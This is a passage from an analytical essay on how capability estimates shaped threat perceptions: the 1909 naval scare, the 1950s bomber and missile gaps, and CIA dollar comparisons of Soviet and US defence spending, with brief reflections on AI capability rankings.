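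The British government had included two dreadnoughts in the previous year's programme. It now proposed four and asked for power to order four more if needed. The public campaign's slogan was "We want eight and we won't wait", and in July the government confirmed the second four.

Germany had ten dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912, three fewer than even the forecast that assumed no acceleration. It did not reach 21 until after the war had started.

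The reports of early contracts were true. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German programme, admitted this to the German parliament at the end of March 1909, explaining that he had wanted a better price. But the Admiralty wrongly assumed that ships begun early would be finished early. McKenna told Parliament in 1911 that Germany had promised the contracts early "only for financial and labour reasons". The Admiralty had also taken larger first payments for the new ships as a sign of faster work, but the payments were larger only because the ships cost more.

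Seligmann adds that German yards needed 36 to 40 months for a large ship. The German navy kept changing designs, and a supplier with a near monopoly delivered armour late. British visitors saw excellent workshops but never learned about the delays. In August 1908 Admiral Fisher, the Royal Navy's professional head, had even written to McKenna that the Germans might start an extra ship for an innocent reason, that their dockyards were short of work.

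### Whether the forecasts changed anyone's mind

Some historians suspect that the Admiralty used the forecasts to get money it already wanted. David Lloyd George, the chancellor, dismissed the evidence at the time as "contractors' gossip". Seligmann disagrees, and his evidence about McKenna is strong. The prime minister had appointed McKenna in 1908 largely to resist the navy's demands. McKenna reversed his position after the reports arrived, risked his career and gave the same reasons in private letters. An admiral on the Admiralty's board also gave the forecasts of 17 and 21 in a private letter to a colleague, whom he had no reason to alarm.

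The admirals are a weaker case because the junior members of the board had pressed for higher spending in December 1907, months before anyone reported early contracts. The forecasts gave them a better argument for an increase they already supported.

The Admiralty could be careful about its sources, but it was much less careful about interpreting what it learned. It distrusted H. H. Mulliner, an arms manufacturer who had warned about Krupp in 1906, because his firm stood to profit from British orders, and asked for confirmation from someone "unprejudiced". Tirpitz's denials made matters worse because British officials had caught him placing orders early and no longer believed what he said about completion dates. Fisher wrote that Britain needed "a large margin against lying". Tirpitz's statement about the dates was true, but the British had no reason to trust it, which is the problem Fearon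 describes.

Good news about German shipbuilding had less effect than bad news. On 29 March, 13 days after his speech, McKenna told Parliament that Germany now said it would not have 13 dreadnoughts until the end of 1912. Britain still ordered the second four ships, but the government gave different reasons. In Hansard's *Shipbuilding Naval Policy*, McKenna cites new Italian and Austrian programmes of four ships each and compares the eight ships Britain had laid down over three years with Germany's 11. That comparison began in 1906–7, after Britain had started HMS Dreadnought, so it left out part of the British lead. McKenna conceded that Britain was in no immediate danger but argued that at that rate it would lose its superiority in 10 or 15 years.

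In 1911 the MP Robert Harcourt asked why Britain was building up to 20 dreadnoughts instead of 16 if the government had accepted the lower German figure. McKenna replied that the subject was too large for an answer to a parliamentary question (Hansard, 1911).

The scare clearly led to faster building. The navy's budget for the following year was £40.6 million, which McKenna called "gigantic" (Hansard 1910). Germany could not keep up. According to Bönker, its government struggled to raise new taxes, and more and more critics argued that the money should go to the army. When war began in 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts built or under construction and Germany had 26. The policy had worked by the navy's own standards, even though the forecast behind it was wrong.

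The naval race's effect on the danger of war is harder to judge. Many Germans feared a British attack on their fleet, and British-German talks on limiting the race failed. Bönker does not think the race caused the decision for war. But losing it added to the German elite's fear of decline, which Bönker considers a necessary condition for the risks Germany took in July 1914. That fits the models of preventive war, though Germany's leaders had other reasons to fear the future, and we cannot know what would have happened without the naval race.

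### What leaders and intelligence services look at

The Admiralty had known for three years that Germany's capacity was growing before secret orders alarmed officials. In *Knowing the Adversary*, Yarhi-Milo found that political leaders in later rivalries also paid more attention to a rival's conduct than to its arsenal. She studied British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American views of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term.

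Yarhi-Milo read more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. In each case she checked whether officials' beliefs about the rival's intentions shifted in response to a particular indicator, such as an invasion or a change in the number of weapons, and whether the officials gave that indicator as their reason. The second check matters because an arms build-up and an aggressive policy often occur together.

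Intelligence services relied heavily on military counts. In April 1938 the British chiefs of staff estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. They generally judged the risk of war from such estimates. In the late 1970s, American agencies that thought Soviet forces were weaker also thought Soviet aims were more moderate. Yarhi-Milo attributes this reliance on counts to expertise, arguing that an organisation that has spent years counting missiles will use the count to answer other questions too. The reasoning could be circular, because analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to forecast Soviet forces and then used the forecasts to infer intentions.

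Leaders relied on their existing beliefs, their rival's actions and their impressions of the people they met. In February 1978 Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, sent the president a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant. It did not mention Soviet weapons, although American officials agreed that the military balance was moving in Moscow's favour. Carter changed his mind about Soviet aims only after the invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. He took the invasion personally because he had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, six months earlier and come away believing that they understood each other. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, did not change his view after the invasion.

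The leaders' method of judging an adversary from personal meetings was not reliably better. Neville Chamberlain met Hitler in September 1938 and thought him "a man who could be relied upon". But Reagan had concluded by mid-1988, largely from his meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev, that Soviet aims had changed. The American intelligence agencies, still watching Soviet weapons programmes, did not revise their view until mid-1989.

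These findings concern beliefs about what a rival wants, but figures on military strength still affected what leaders thought it could do. German rearmament alerted British ministers to the danger and limited their options, though it was not their main evidence of Hitler's plans. All three cases involve Western democracies judging dictatorships, because the dictatorships' records are too thin for the same kind of study.

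A leader will therefore probably use a capability index to decide how urgent a problem is and what responses are possible. The index is less likely to change the leader's view of the rival's aims. If it shows China catching up in AI, a president who already distrusts China may see a plan for domination, while one who doesn't may see successful companies. The president's intelligence advisers may treat the same index as evidence of Chinese intentions. Leaders respond to what is vivid, so a figure should have more influence when it comes with a striking event, such as a Chinese model's unexpected first place on an AI leaderboard. A better-built index that changes by a few points a year could affect policy less than a poor one that makes the news.

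### Rankings that shame governments

Better statistical evidence comes from rankings of governments' own performance. Kelley and Simmons, in *Politics by Number*, studied the US State Department's annual report on human trafficking, published since 2001. The report places countries in three tiers, and in 2004 the department added a watch list between the second tier and the third, which is the worst.

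Kelley and Simmons asked whether the report made governments more likely to pass laws against all forms of trafficking. They followed about 160 countries from 2000 to 2011, 107 of which passed such a law in that period, and estimated how a country's chance of passing one in a given year varied with its rating. They controlled for civil liberties, the share of women in parliament, what neighbouring countries had done and whether the country had ratified the United Nations agreement on trafficking.

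Countries in the report were about 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to pass a law in a given year as countries outside it. If an unrated country had a 3 per cent chance, a similar rated one would have about 11 per cent. Countries on the watch list were nearly five times as likely to pass a law as unrated ones, and those in the worst tier were seven to eight times as likely. Even countries in the top tier were more likely to act than unrated ones, perhaps to protect their rating. American aid on its own had little effect.

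Kelley and Simmons found no sign that the State Department had rated countries that were about to act anyway. The department tended to include countries where trafficking was severe and information was available, and it gave bad ratings to countries with worse corruption and weaker civil liberties, which were less likely to legislate. They accept that statistics like theirs can't prove cause and effect. A government can also pass a law to improve its rating and then fail to enforce it.

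A ranking of this kind works because the government that receives the bad rating can fix it. A minister whose department is on a watch list faces embarrassment at home and abroad, and passing a law is a fairly easy way to end it. The main readers of an index of a rival's strength are in a government that can build more, negotiate or threaten, but cannot change the rival's score by reforming itself. The rival, for its part, has no reason to be ashamed of a high score.

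The two kinds overlap when a ranking includes the reader's own country. Kelley and Simmons found that a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable performance adds to the pressure, and the two-power standard was such a line for Britain. Once forecasts showed that the navy might fall below it, ministers had to explain themselves to Parliament and the newspapers. An official whose country drops to second place in AI could feel the same pressure, whatever the ranking measures.

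### Isolating the effect of a rival's rank

Neither the archives nor the trafficking ratings can show how much a rival's rank alone increases fear. In 1909 the news of Germany's likely total arrived together with the news of its secret orders, so historians cannot separate their effects. A survey experiment could isolate the effect of rank. Researchers would randomly assign people to see a ranking with the rival close behind, a ranking with the rival far behind, or no ranking, then ask how threatening the rival seemed and whether the government should spend more on arms.

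To test the theory of preventive war, the experiment would also have to vary the trend in the gap. Some people would learn that the gap was twice as wide a year ago, and others that it had not changed. Asking separately about support for using force and for spending would show whether a shrinking lead raises one more than the other. Yarhi-Milo's work suggests recording people's prior views of the rival, since hawks and doves may draw opposite conclusions from the same number.

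Members of the public don't see secret intelligence or bear responsibility for starting a war, so their answers would be an uncertain guide to what ministers would do. Their answers would better indicate the pressure ministers face from voters, which was considerable in 1909.

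## The bomber gap and the missile gap, 1955 to 1961

In the second half of the 1950s, Americans had two scares like the one of 1909, first about Soviet bombers and then about Soviet missiles. The US government has since declassified many of the estimates behind them, so historians can compare what analysts forecast with what the Soviet Union built.

### The bomber gap

At an air display in 1955, the Soviet air force apparently flew the same ten Bison heavy bombers around the reviewing stand in different formations. Western observers thought there were at least 20. Since some aircraft in any fleet are always under repair, 20 in the air implied up to 40 in total, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*. A second new heavy bomber appeared that July. Analysts already expected the Soviet Union to want a large fleet that could reach America, and they took these aircraft as the start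 of mass production. Between 1955 and 1957 they projected 700 to 800 heavy bombers. The Soviet Union never had more than 150, plus 50 used as tankers, according to former CIA analyst Raymond Garthoff in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*.

The U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956. CIA analysts used its photographs to study the aircraft factories, and by 1958 they had brought the bomber projections close to reality. The lower bomber estimates then contributed to the mistaken missile estimates. In a November 1968 review of the missile estimates, filed with the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), CIA official Howard Stoertz wrote that analysts had presumed Moscow was cutting back its bombers in favour of missiles. Moscow did give missiles priority, but the analysts had badly misjudged the timing.

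### Five forecasts for 1961

Until early 1957, American analysts expected the first Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) to be ready for use in 1960 or 1961, an estimate Garthoff considers close to correct. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test, and in October it launched Sputnik. By December the analysts had brought the date forward to between mid-1958 and mid-1959.

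The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) was a National Intelligence Estimate, a secret forecast that all the intelligence agencies discussed and in which any of them could record a dissent. It defines a first capability as ten prototype missiles and a "substantial" one as 500, and describes both definitions as arbitrary. The analysts thought the Soviet Union could have 500 missiles two or at most three years after the first ten, so between mid-1960 and mid-1962. (Stoertz later gave the range as mid-1960 to mid-1961.) They had evidence of four launches from the new test range, two of which had put satellites into orbit. The intelligence chief of the Joint Staff doubted that the ICBM tests had even begun. The analysts had picked the figure of 500 in order to ask how soon the Soviet Union could reach it, and they had no evidence that anyone in Moscow had chosen it.

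A panel of missile experts had predicted 20 to 30 more Soviet test launches by July 1959, but when it met that August the Soviet Union had made only 15. According to *Closing the Missile Gap*, by the CIA analysts Parkinson and Potter, the panel concluded that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace. In February 1960 the agencies issued a new forecast, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, which the State Department's Office of the Historian has published. The agencies now expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. The lower figure was based on one factory making the missiles, and the higher figure on two.

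The table shows how the forecasts of Soviet launchers for 1961 changed.

| Date of estimate | Main estimate | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 500 missiles | no separate figure | no separate figure |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | about 140 |
| August 1960 | between the other two | about 200 | about 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | 10–25 |

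The true number, which analysts worked out later in the 1960s, was four.

### How the error arose

American radar and listening stations tracked the Soviet missile tests. In February 1961 Sherman Kent, who chaired the CIA's Board of National Estimates, was confident that they had detected virtually all the successful ones. Analysts could use this evidence to estimate the missile's range, accuracy and warhead fairly well, but they could not tell from test flights how many missiles were ready to launch elsewhere.

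The launch sites were much harder to find. President Eisenhower stopped the U-2 flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests and hopes for arms control. The flights ended for good when the Soviet Union shot one down on 1 May 1960. That spring an interagency group reviewed about 95 suspected sites. It could confirm only the test range, and rated four other sites as possible and none as probable.

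The analysts then had to decide what an unsuccessful search meant. Stoertz writes that they refused to treat a lack of firm evidence of deployment as evidence that there was none. That was sensible while most of the country was unphotographed, but it became harder to defend for a large force. In the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), issued that June, the main estimate of 50 to 100 launchers implied 10 to 15 working launch complexes. Nobody had confirmed a single one outside the test range. If complexes are scattered at random and a search recognises every one in the area it covers, then

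chance of missing them all = (1 − share of the area searched) ^ number of complexes

If there were ten complexes, the chance of missing all of them would be about 11 per cent after searching a fifth of the area and about one in a thousand after searching half. The real odds were less clear because Soviet secrecy was strict and analysts weren't sure what a complex looked like. Still, the failure to find any should have counted for more than it did.

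The CIA's missile specialists, Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, learned from American contractors how much work it took to deploy missiles. By that standard, a Soviet force of 500 missiles would have needed up to half a million construction workers and many factories, and Proctor and Inlow found no trace of such an effort.

The analysts had no missile sites to count, so they reasoned from what the Soviet Union could build and what it should want. They thought one large factory could produce 10 to 15 missiles a month, which would leave 125 to 200 for the armed forces by mid-1961 after allowing for tests and space launches. They also calculated how many missiles it would take to destroy American bases and cities, using American standards for sufficient damage because they didn't know the Soviet ones. With both methods, they predicted a large, steadily growing force and didn't account for the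 possibility that the Soviet Union would decide to wait.

The Soviet leaders had probably made such a decision. Their first ICBM, the SS-6, weighed about 500,000 pounds, travelled by rail and used fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. American analysts later concluded that Moscow had chosen in about 1958 to deploy only a few and to develop a smaller replacement. The Americans had assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy the SS-6 widely because it flew reliably in tests. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact in two papers that year. By Fearon's reasoning, they should have discounted it, because Khrushchev could have made the claim just as easily if it were false.

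The analysts still had to turn all this into a number. In an unpublished draft from February 1961, written for the CIA director's briefings to Congress, Kent called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal" and wrote that his colleagues would rather not estimate numbers. They could have waited for better evidence on a less important weapon. But the ICBM was the one threat to which the United States had no answer, so he felt that "we do not have the option whether or not to talk in numbers". Military planners needed a figure, and if the CIA had refused to supply one, they would probably have used the Air Force's.

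In June 1961 Roger Hilsman, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, wanted the agencies to publish two estimates for government readers, one of the force the Soviet Union probably had and one of the largest force it could have, which he put at 200 launchers. This range might have been a compromise. It would have shown the uncertainty more clearly, but it would also have given anyone who wanted a bigger budget a higher number to cite.

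### The Air Force, Army and Navy dissents

The military services tended to forecast the threat that suited them. The Air Force, which ran America's bombers and land-based missiles, gave the highest forecasts, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. In February 1960 the Air Force predicted 880 Soviet launchers by mid-1964, and in June 1961 it predicted 1,450 by mid-1966. The agencies attached 36 dissenting footnotes to the estimate of August 1960, and Parkinson and Potter think these footnotes advanced the services' short-term interests.

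The Air Force told the other agencies about a large number of suspected launch sites but did not share the evidence until the head of the joint missile committee, himself an Air Force colonel, asked for it in writing. In June 1961 it suspected about 20 areas beyond the six it considered well supported, and it predicted that if some proved to be mistakes, others would undoubtedly replace them, a claim that no search could have disproved. By September it was citing the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy as a sign of a substantial missile force. This reversed the reasoning Yarhi-Milo found among intelligence agencies, which inferred intentions from weapons.

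Budget interests don't fully explain the estimates. The State Department had no missiles to buy, yet its figure for mid-1961 was 75 to 125 launchers, higher than the main estimate. The Army and Navy also argued, with good reason, that launchers for such a heavy missile would have been hard to hide and that the test range had shown no sign of a prototype field launcher until 1960. Dismissing every service's figure as self-interested would have meant rejecting the best forecasts along with the worst.

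### Comparing a forecast with a plan

Stoertz concluded that the estimates "contributed to the 'missile gap' crisis, but they did not cause it". He blamed the shock of the Soviet missile and space launches in 1957 and the habit of publicly comparing projected Soviet forces with planned American ones. The intelligence agencies had made no such comparison and kept their estimates secret, but the Eisenhower administration's defenders and critics both used what they knew of the estimates to support their own comparisons.

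These comparisons set an American figure from a programme with a budget and a timetable against a Soviet figure that was a guess about what a hidden programme might achieve. If the United States planned to have 60 missiles on a certain date and the Soviet Union was forecast to have 200, the Soviet Union would seem to lead by more than three to one. If the Soviet Union instead had only the four launchers it actually had in 1961, the United States would lead by 15 to one.

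Neil McElroy, the defence secretary, told Congress in 1959 that the Soviet Union could soon have a three-to-one superiority in missiles. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, testified that there was no gap, because the agencies now estimated what the Soviet Union intended to build rather than what it could build. The change looked convenient to suspicious senators. Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing a week later by demanding to know why "the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed". Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, answered that the agencies also had more evidence than before, but he failed to convince the senators.

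A count of missiles alone also left out the bombers that would carry most of America's nuclear weapons for years to come. In the February 1960 estimate, analysts thought that even with 400 to 500 missiles on launchers, more than double the number they expected, Soviet leaders would have to expect retaliation from bombers already in the air, protected missile sites, aircraft carriers and submarines. That reasoning is much closer to a net assessment than a missile count is. The count did matter for one real danger, a surprise attack on bombers still on the ground. In June 1961 analysts calculated that roughly 100 launchers would give the Soviet Union a moderate assurance of severely damaging the bomber bases.

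Stoertz worked for one of the agencies he was judging, and the CIA had asked for the paper so that its director could use it with the incoming Nixon administration, so a verdict that spread the blame was convenient. But the sequence of events supports his verdict. Between 1957 and 1960, the main forecast for 1961 fell from as many as 500 missiles to 200 or fewer, while the public argument became fiercer.

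### More missiles, and an election

In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the retired CIA analysts Bird and Bird write that the United States began or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once after the Soviet successes of 1957. Much of this was a reaction to publicly known launches and would probably have happened without any intelligence estimate. The United States deployed its first ICBM unit in 1959, and Bird and Bird think it may have been ahead from then on.

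The build-up continued even after senior officials began to doubt the gap. Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defence secretary, told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no sign of one. In March Kennedy asked Congress for more Polaris submarines and for twice the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. In a 1967 speech McNamara said that with better information about Soviet plans it would not have needed such a large arsenal. His statement is good evidence that the forecasts made the United States build missiles faster, although Kennedy's campaign promises and pressure from the Air Force also contributed.

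Kennedy had made the gap a major issue in the 1960 election and blamed Eisenhower for it. The National Security Agency's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, written by one of its analysts, defends Kennedy as "merely reflecting" the estimates of the time. That defense is only partly fair. The agencies had not substantially changed their main figure for mid-1961 by election day, but the Army's and Navy's figures were far lower. The analyst also recalls that a joint study group had found by April 1960 that the test range was the only working Soviet ICBM site. Kennedy won the popular vote by less than 0.2 percentage points, so almost any issue could have made the difference, and nobody can show that this one did.

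The American build-up may also have helped create the threat it was meant to answer. Garthoff criticises the estimators for treating Soviet plans as fixed, when American policy, including the response to their own estimates, could change those plans. The estimators leaned towards the worst case because they believed that overestimating the threat would only add some extra insurance. That belief overlooks the security dilemma. The Soviet force levelled off at 209 launchers between 1963 and 1965, then grew quickly and reached the Air Force's figure of 1,450 in 1971. By then Moscow was facing a large and real American missile force. It also had other reasons to expand, including its humiliation over Cuba in 1962.

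### What the satellites showed

In August 1960 an American CORONA reconnaissance satellite returned its first film, which held more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights had produced. The early images were still too coarse to settle the argument over the missile gap. Bird and Bird describe the difficulty as proving a negative, because a single photograph could confirm a missile site but only very wide coverage could show that hundreds did not exist.

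By the summer of 1961 the analysts had that coverage. They set out their findings on 21 September in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which the Office of the Historian has also published. They believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. They had identified three complexes, all still under construction, and found that many suspected sites were empty.

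Other sources helped analysts interpret the photographs. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, had reported in the spring that Khrushchev was bluffing. Test launches showed that the Soviet Union was developing new missiles, which explained why it had deployed so few of the old ones. This gave analysts a reason to believe that the missiles they had not found had never existed.

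U.S. intelligence analysts cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25. The Air Force dissented again and held to about 50 for mid-1961. The analysts forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the Soviet Union had 91 by then.

The same estimate put the number of Soviet launchers for medium-range missiles at 250 to 300, most of them close enough to hit NATO countries in Europe. A West German or British minister who followed only the ICBM count would therefore have learned little about the danger to his own country.

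### The Gilpatric speech and Cuba

Four days after the agencies agreed the estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to spread fear of the gap, published its main finding in *The Washington Post*. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, made the government's own announcement on 21 October 1961 in a speech to business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia. He listed American forces, including about 600 intercontinental bombers and 96 missiles on submarines at sea. Even after a surprise attack, he said, the United States could strike back with at least as much as the Soviet Union could deliver by striking first. Gilpatric was comparing what each side could do in a war, which people had seldom done when arguing publicly about missile numbers.

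Gilpatric gave the speech during a crisis over Berlin. Khrushchev had threatened to sign a treaty with East Germany that would end Western rights in the city, and his supposed missiles made the threat more frightening. Bird and Bird credit the new intelligence with exposing his deception as the crisis was reaching its peak. But it is hard to show that the speech calmed the crisis. Khrushchev had dropped his deadline for the treaty on 17 October, four days before the speech, and American and Soviet tanks confronted each other in Berlin six days after it.

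On Blainey's theory, the correction should have made war less likely, because the American estimate now matched what Soviet leaders already knew. But Washington also learned from it how vulnerable the Soviet Union was. In early September, as the new evidence was coming in, the White House aide Carl Kaysen had outlined a limited surprise attack on Soviet bomber and missile bases, to be used if the Berlin crisis led to war. The plan, which Kennedy never ordered carried out, would have made little sense if the Soviet Union had had 200 missiles ready.

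Whether the speech helped cause the Cuban missile crisis is still disputed. Hilsman later argued that Soviet leaders were most alarmed to learn that the Americans knew they were ahead. Khrushchev could no longer rely on bluffing, and building enough ICBMs would take years. In the spring of 1962 he decided to put shorter-range missiles in Cuba. The plan was for 40 launchers. The Soviet Union had 38 ICBM launchers at home, so the plan would have roughly doubled the number of land-based launchers that could hit the United States.

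In his memoirs, however, Khrushchev said he sent the missiles mainly to protect Cuba from an American invasion, though he added that they would also have evened up the balance of power. He had reason to fear an invasion a year after the American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs. Some historians give more weight to Berlin or to the American missiles in Turkey. The Soviet Union was also behind before Gilpatric spoke, and Alsop's readers knew it. At most, then, the speech made the weakness official and harder for Khrushchev to tolerate. Kennedy could have embarrassed him less by telling him privately, but that would not have reassured American voters or the allies in Berlin.

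## The CIA's dollar comparisons of Soviet and American defence

By the late 1960s, satellites had given American analysts a fairly reliable count of Soviet missiles, ships and aircraft. The analysts still had no common unit for adding them up, which is Kitchen's objection to totals of this kind. The CIA used dollars as the unit, and during the 1970s it regularly published a comparison of Soviet and American defence on that basis. Both sides in the argument over the American defence budget came to rely on the comparison or attack it.

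### Pricing Soviet forces in dollars

The Soviet government released one figure a year for its defence spending, and hardly anyone in the West believed it. CIA analysts worked from the forces instead. As the CIA's *Soviet and US Defense Activities, 1970-79* (1980) explains, they listed Soviet units, weapons and supporting activities, estimated what each would cost in the United States, and added up the results:

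dollar cost = (quantity of item 1 × its American price) + (quantity of item 2 × its American price) + …

The CIA's analysts valued a Soviet soldier at the pay of an American doing similar work, and a Soviet tank at what it would have cost to build in America. They then compared the total with what the United States had actually spent, using one year's prices throughout so that inflation would not look like growth. They had to estimate research more roughly, and they trusted that part least.

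The result is a composite index weighted by American prices. In *CIA Estimates of Soviet Military Expenditure* (1980), the RAND economist Abraham Becker told a congressional subcommittee that the comparison had to be made in money, because any other common measure, such as firepower, is hard to estimate and depends on the analyst's judgement. But a weapon's price does not measure how well it works, and some expensive weapons work badly.

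The CIA's *A Dollar Cost Comparison of Soviet and US Defense Activities, 1966-76* (1977) put the cost of Soviet defence activities in 1976 at about $120 billion in 1975 prices, roughly a third more than the United States spent. By its estimates, the Soviet lead had grown every year after 1971. The report also gives several other ways of making the comparison.

| What the analysts compared | Result |
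|---|---|
| All defence, 1976 | Soviet total about 33% higher |
| All defence except pensions, 1976 | Soviet total about 40% higher |
| Weapons and construction, 1976 | Soviet total about 100% higher |
| All defence, 1966 to 1976 added together | about equal |
| All defence except personnel, 1966 to 1976 added together | American total about 10% higher |

Advocates of a larger American budget could quote the third row, and opponents the fifth. Becker thought spending over a decade was a better clue to military strength than one year's spending, because most of the weapons in a force date from earlier years. By that measure, the two sides were about level. But much of American spending in the late 1960s went to fighting in Vietnam, and ammunition fired there added nothing to the forces of 1976.

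The comparison also depended on what counted as defence. The 1977 comparison included Soviet internal security troops, whom the CIA left out by 1980 because they mainly did police work. It also included a large Soviet force with no American counterpart, the missiles and bombers for use in Europe and Asia. Some of the growth in Soviet manpower was a response to China, but a division on the Chinese border counted as much as one in East Germany.

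The CIA thought its total for Soviet defence was unlikely to be wrong by more than 15 per cent, though it admitted that this judgement was partly subjective. Excluding pensions, the Soviet figure for 1976 was $118 billion and the American one $84 billion. Cutting the Soviet figure by 15 per cent leaves about $100 billion, still well above the American one. But revisions to the estimates could change the ratio as much as a real build-up. In January 1975 the CIA estimated that the Soviet total for 1974 was 20 per cent above the American one. *A Dollar Comparison of Soviet and US Defense Activities, 1965-1975* (1976), issued by the CIA 13 months later, put the gap for the same year at 30 per cent. On the Soviet side, the analysts had mostly changed the prices they assigned to weapons and activities and, to a lesser extent, their count of weapons.

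### The index-number problem

The CIA could also have made the comparison in roubles, and the answer would have been different. Economists call this the index-number problem.

Suppose there are two countries, East and West. In one year East pays 400,000 soldiers and buys 200 jets, while West pays 200,000 soldiers and buys 400 jets. In West a soldier costs $20,000 a year and a jet $10 million. In East labour is cheap and advanced machinery is scarce, so a soldier costs 5,000 roubles a year and a jet 10 million roubles.

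| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers, in dollars | $8 billion | $4 billion |
| Jets, in dollars | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| **Total in dollars** | **$10 billion** | **$8 billion** |
| Soldiers, in roubles | 2 billion | 1 billion |
| Jets, in roubles | 2 billion | 4 billion |
| **Total in roubles** | **4 billion** | **5 billion** |

East's effort is 25 per cent larger in dollars, and West's is 25 per cent larger in roubles. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because each country buys more of what is cheap at home. East hired many soldiers because they cost little, but the dollar calculation values each one at a high Western wage. The CIA acknowledged in 1976 that Soviet planners facing American prices would have chosen a different, cheaper mix of soldiers and equipment.

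Under this method, a pay rise for West's soldiers can also increase East's measured lead. If West doubles its soldiers' pay, its own spending rises to $12 billion and the dollar cost of East's forces rises to $18 billion. East's lead grows from 25 to 50 per cent, although its forces have not changed.

The CIA made a rough calculation in roubles to see how much this mattered, and concluded that the Soviet defence effort was larger than the American one in either currency. For 1976 it was about 40 per cent larger in dollars and 25 per cent larger in roubles, and for 1979 the figures were 50 and 30 per cent.

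Economists often compromise by multiplying the two ratios and taking the square root. In the example, the square root of 1.25 × 0.8 is 1, so East and West are equal. For 1976 the method gives a Soviet lead of about 32 per cent. The CIA used this kind of average in 1984 to compare the whole Soviet and American economies, but it put the dollar figure first in its defence comparisons.

### Holzman's objection and the CIA's reply

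If the CIA's rouble calculation was too crude, the remaining Soviet lead might not have been real either. The economist Franklyn Holzman was one of the most persistent critics of the comparison (*Is There a Soviet-U.S. Military Spending Gap?*, 1980). The critics wanted a proper rouble calculation that priced American forces at what they would have cost the Soviet Union. Soviet industry would have found advanced American electronics and aircraft very expensive to make, so the American total would have risen sharply.

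The CIA accepted the principle but replied that a detailed calculation was nearly impossible. The United States had weapons that Soviet factories did not make and would have had great difficulty copying. The rouble price of these weapons would be enormous or even infinite, which would make the comparison meaningless. If East's factories could build West's jets only at 50 million roubles each, West's forces would cost 21 billion roubles, more than five times East's 4 billion.

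Becker doubted that many American weapons were impossible to copy. He suggested that the CIA could price the nearest Soviet substitute for such weapons, or leave them out of both totals. He expected a detailed calculation to shrink the Soviet lead further but could not say by how much. The CIA's reply shows that a total in roubles would have been unreliable, but it is a poor defence of the dollar figure. A weapon that a rival could hardly make at any price is an important advantage, and the dollar comparison counts it only at its American cost.

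Officials had little interest in the rouble calculation. Major General George Keegan, the Air Force's intelligence chief, wrote to its commanders in 1976 that spending in roubles was "rather meaningless to us, since we don't spend rubles".

### The figures in Congress and the press

The CIA warned in 1977 that its comparison "cannot be used alone to draw inferences about the relative military effectiveness" of the two sides' forces. Judging effectiveness also required information about the weapons, geography, allies, tactics, morale and command. In the 1980 edition, the agency repeated that dollar values measure what goes into a force, not what it can do.

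In 1975 Senator William Proxmire told William Colby, the CIA's director, that a gross estimate of the two countries' spending was of very limited value. Colby agreed and explained, "We do this because of demand for it." Sherman Kent had felt the same pressure over Soviet missiles in 1961.

Officials and journalists were already quoting the ratios, including some from an unpublished draft of October 1975. Donald Rumsfeld, who became defence secretary that November, briefed members of Congress on Soviet spending to argue against budget cuts. In September 1976 a Chicago Tribune reporter wrote that one of the Pentagon's most convincing arguments for a record budget had been a CIA assessment that the Soviet Union was outspending the United States "by as much as 60 percent". The CIA's published figure for 1975 was about 40 per cent, or 50 per cent excluding pensions. The Heritage Foundation, a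 conservative think tank, later warned in *Assessing Defense Spending* that the "spending gap" would widen over the next decade unless America spent more.

Some officials outside the CIA made its point better than it did. In April 1976 President Ford, under whom Rumsfeld served, mocked the alarm over larger Soviet forces by pointing out that a longer roster would not make a football team better than the Dallas Cowboys. Alice Rivlin, director of the Congressional Budget Office, wrote that July that the country should base its spending on its objectives rather than on a comparison with Soviet spending. According to Becker, most of Congress disagreed with her.

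### The rouble revision and Team B

In May 1976 the CIA announced that it was doubling its estimate of Soviet defence spending in roubles. Many people took this to mean that Soviet forces were twice as large as they had thought. The estimate was meant to answer a different question, about how heavily defence weighed on the Soviet economy:

burden = defence spending in roubles ÷ national output in roubles

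The dollar comparison did not depend on this figure, because analysts priced Soviet weapons directly at American costs. Confusing rouble and dollar estimates was an old mistake. When Joseph Alsop, the columnist who had promoted the missile gap, wrote three columns about Soviet spending, an internal CIA memorandum criticised him for treating them as interchangeable.

Business Week investigated the revision in *The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets* (1977). A CIA analyst and one from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had obtained secret Soviet figures showing that the CIA's total for 1970 was about half what it should have been. The CIA raised its estimate of the defence burden from about 6 per cent of Soviet output to between 11 and 13 per cent. The changes for 1975, in billions of roubles, were as follows.

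| | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
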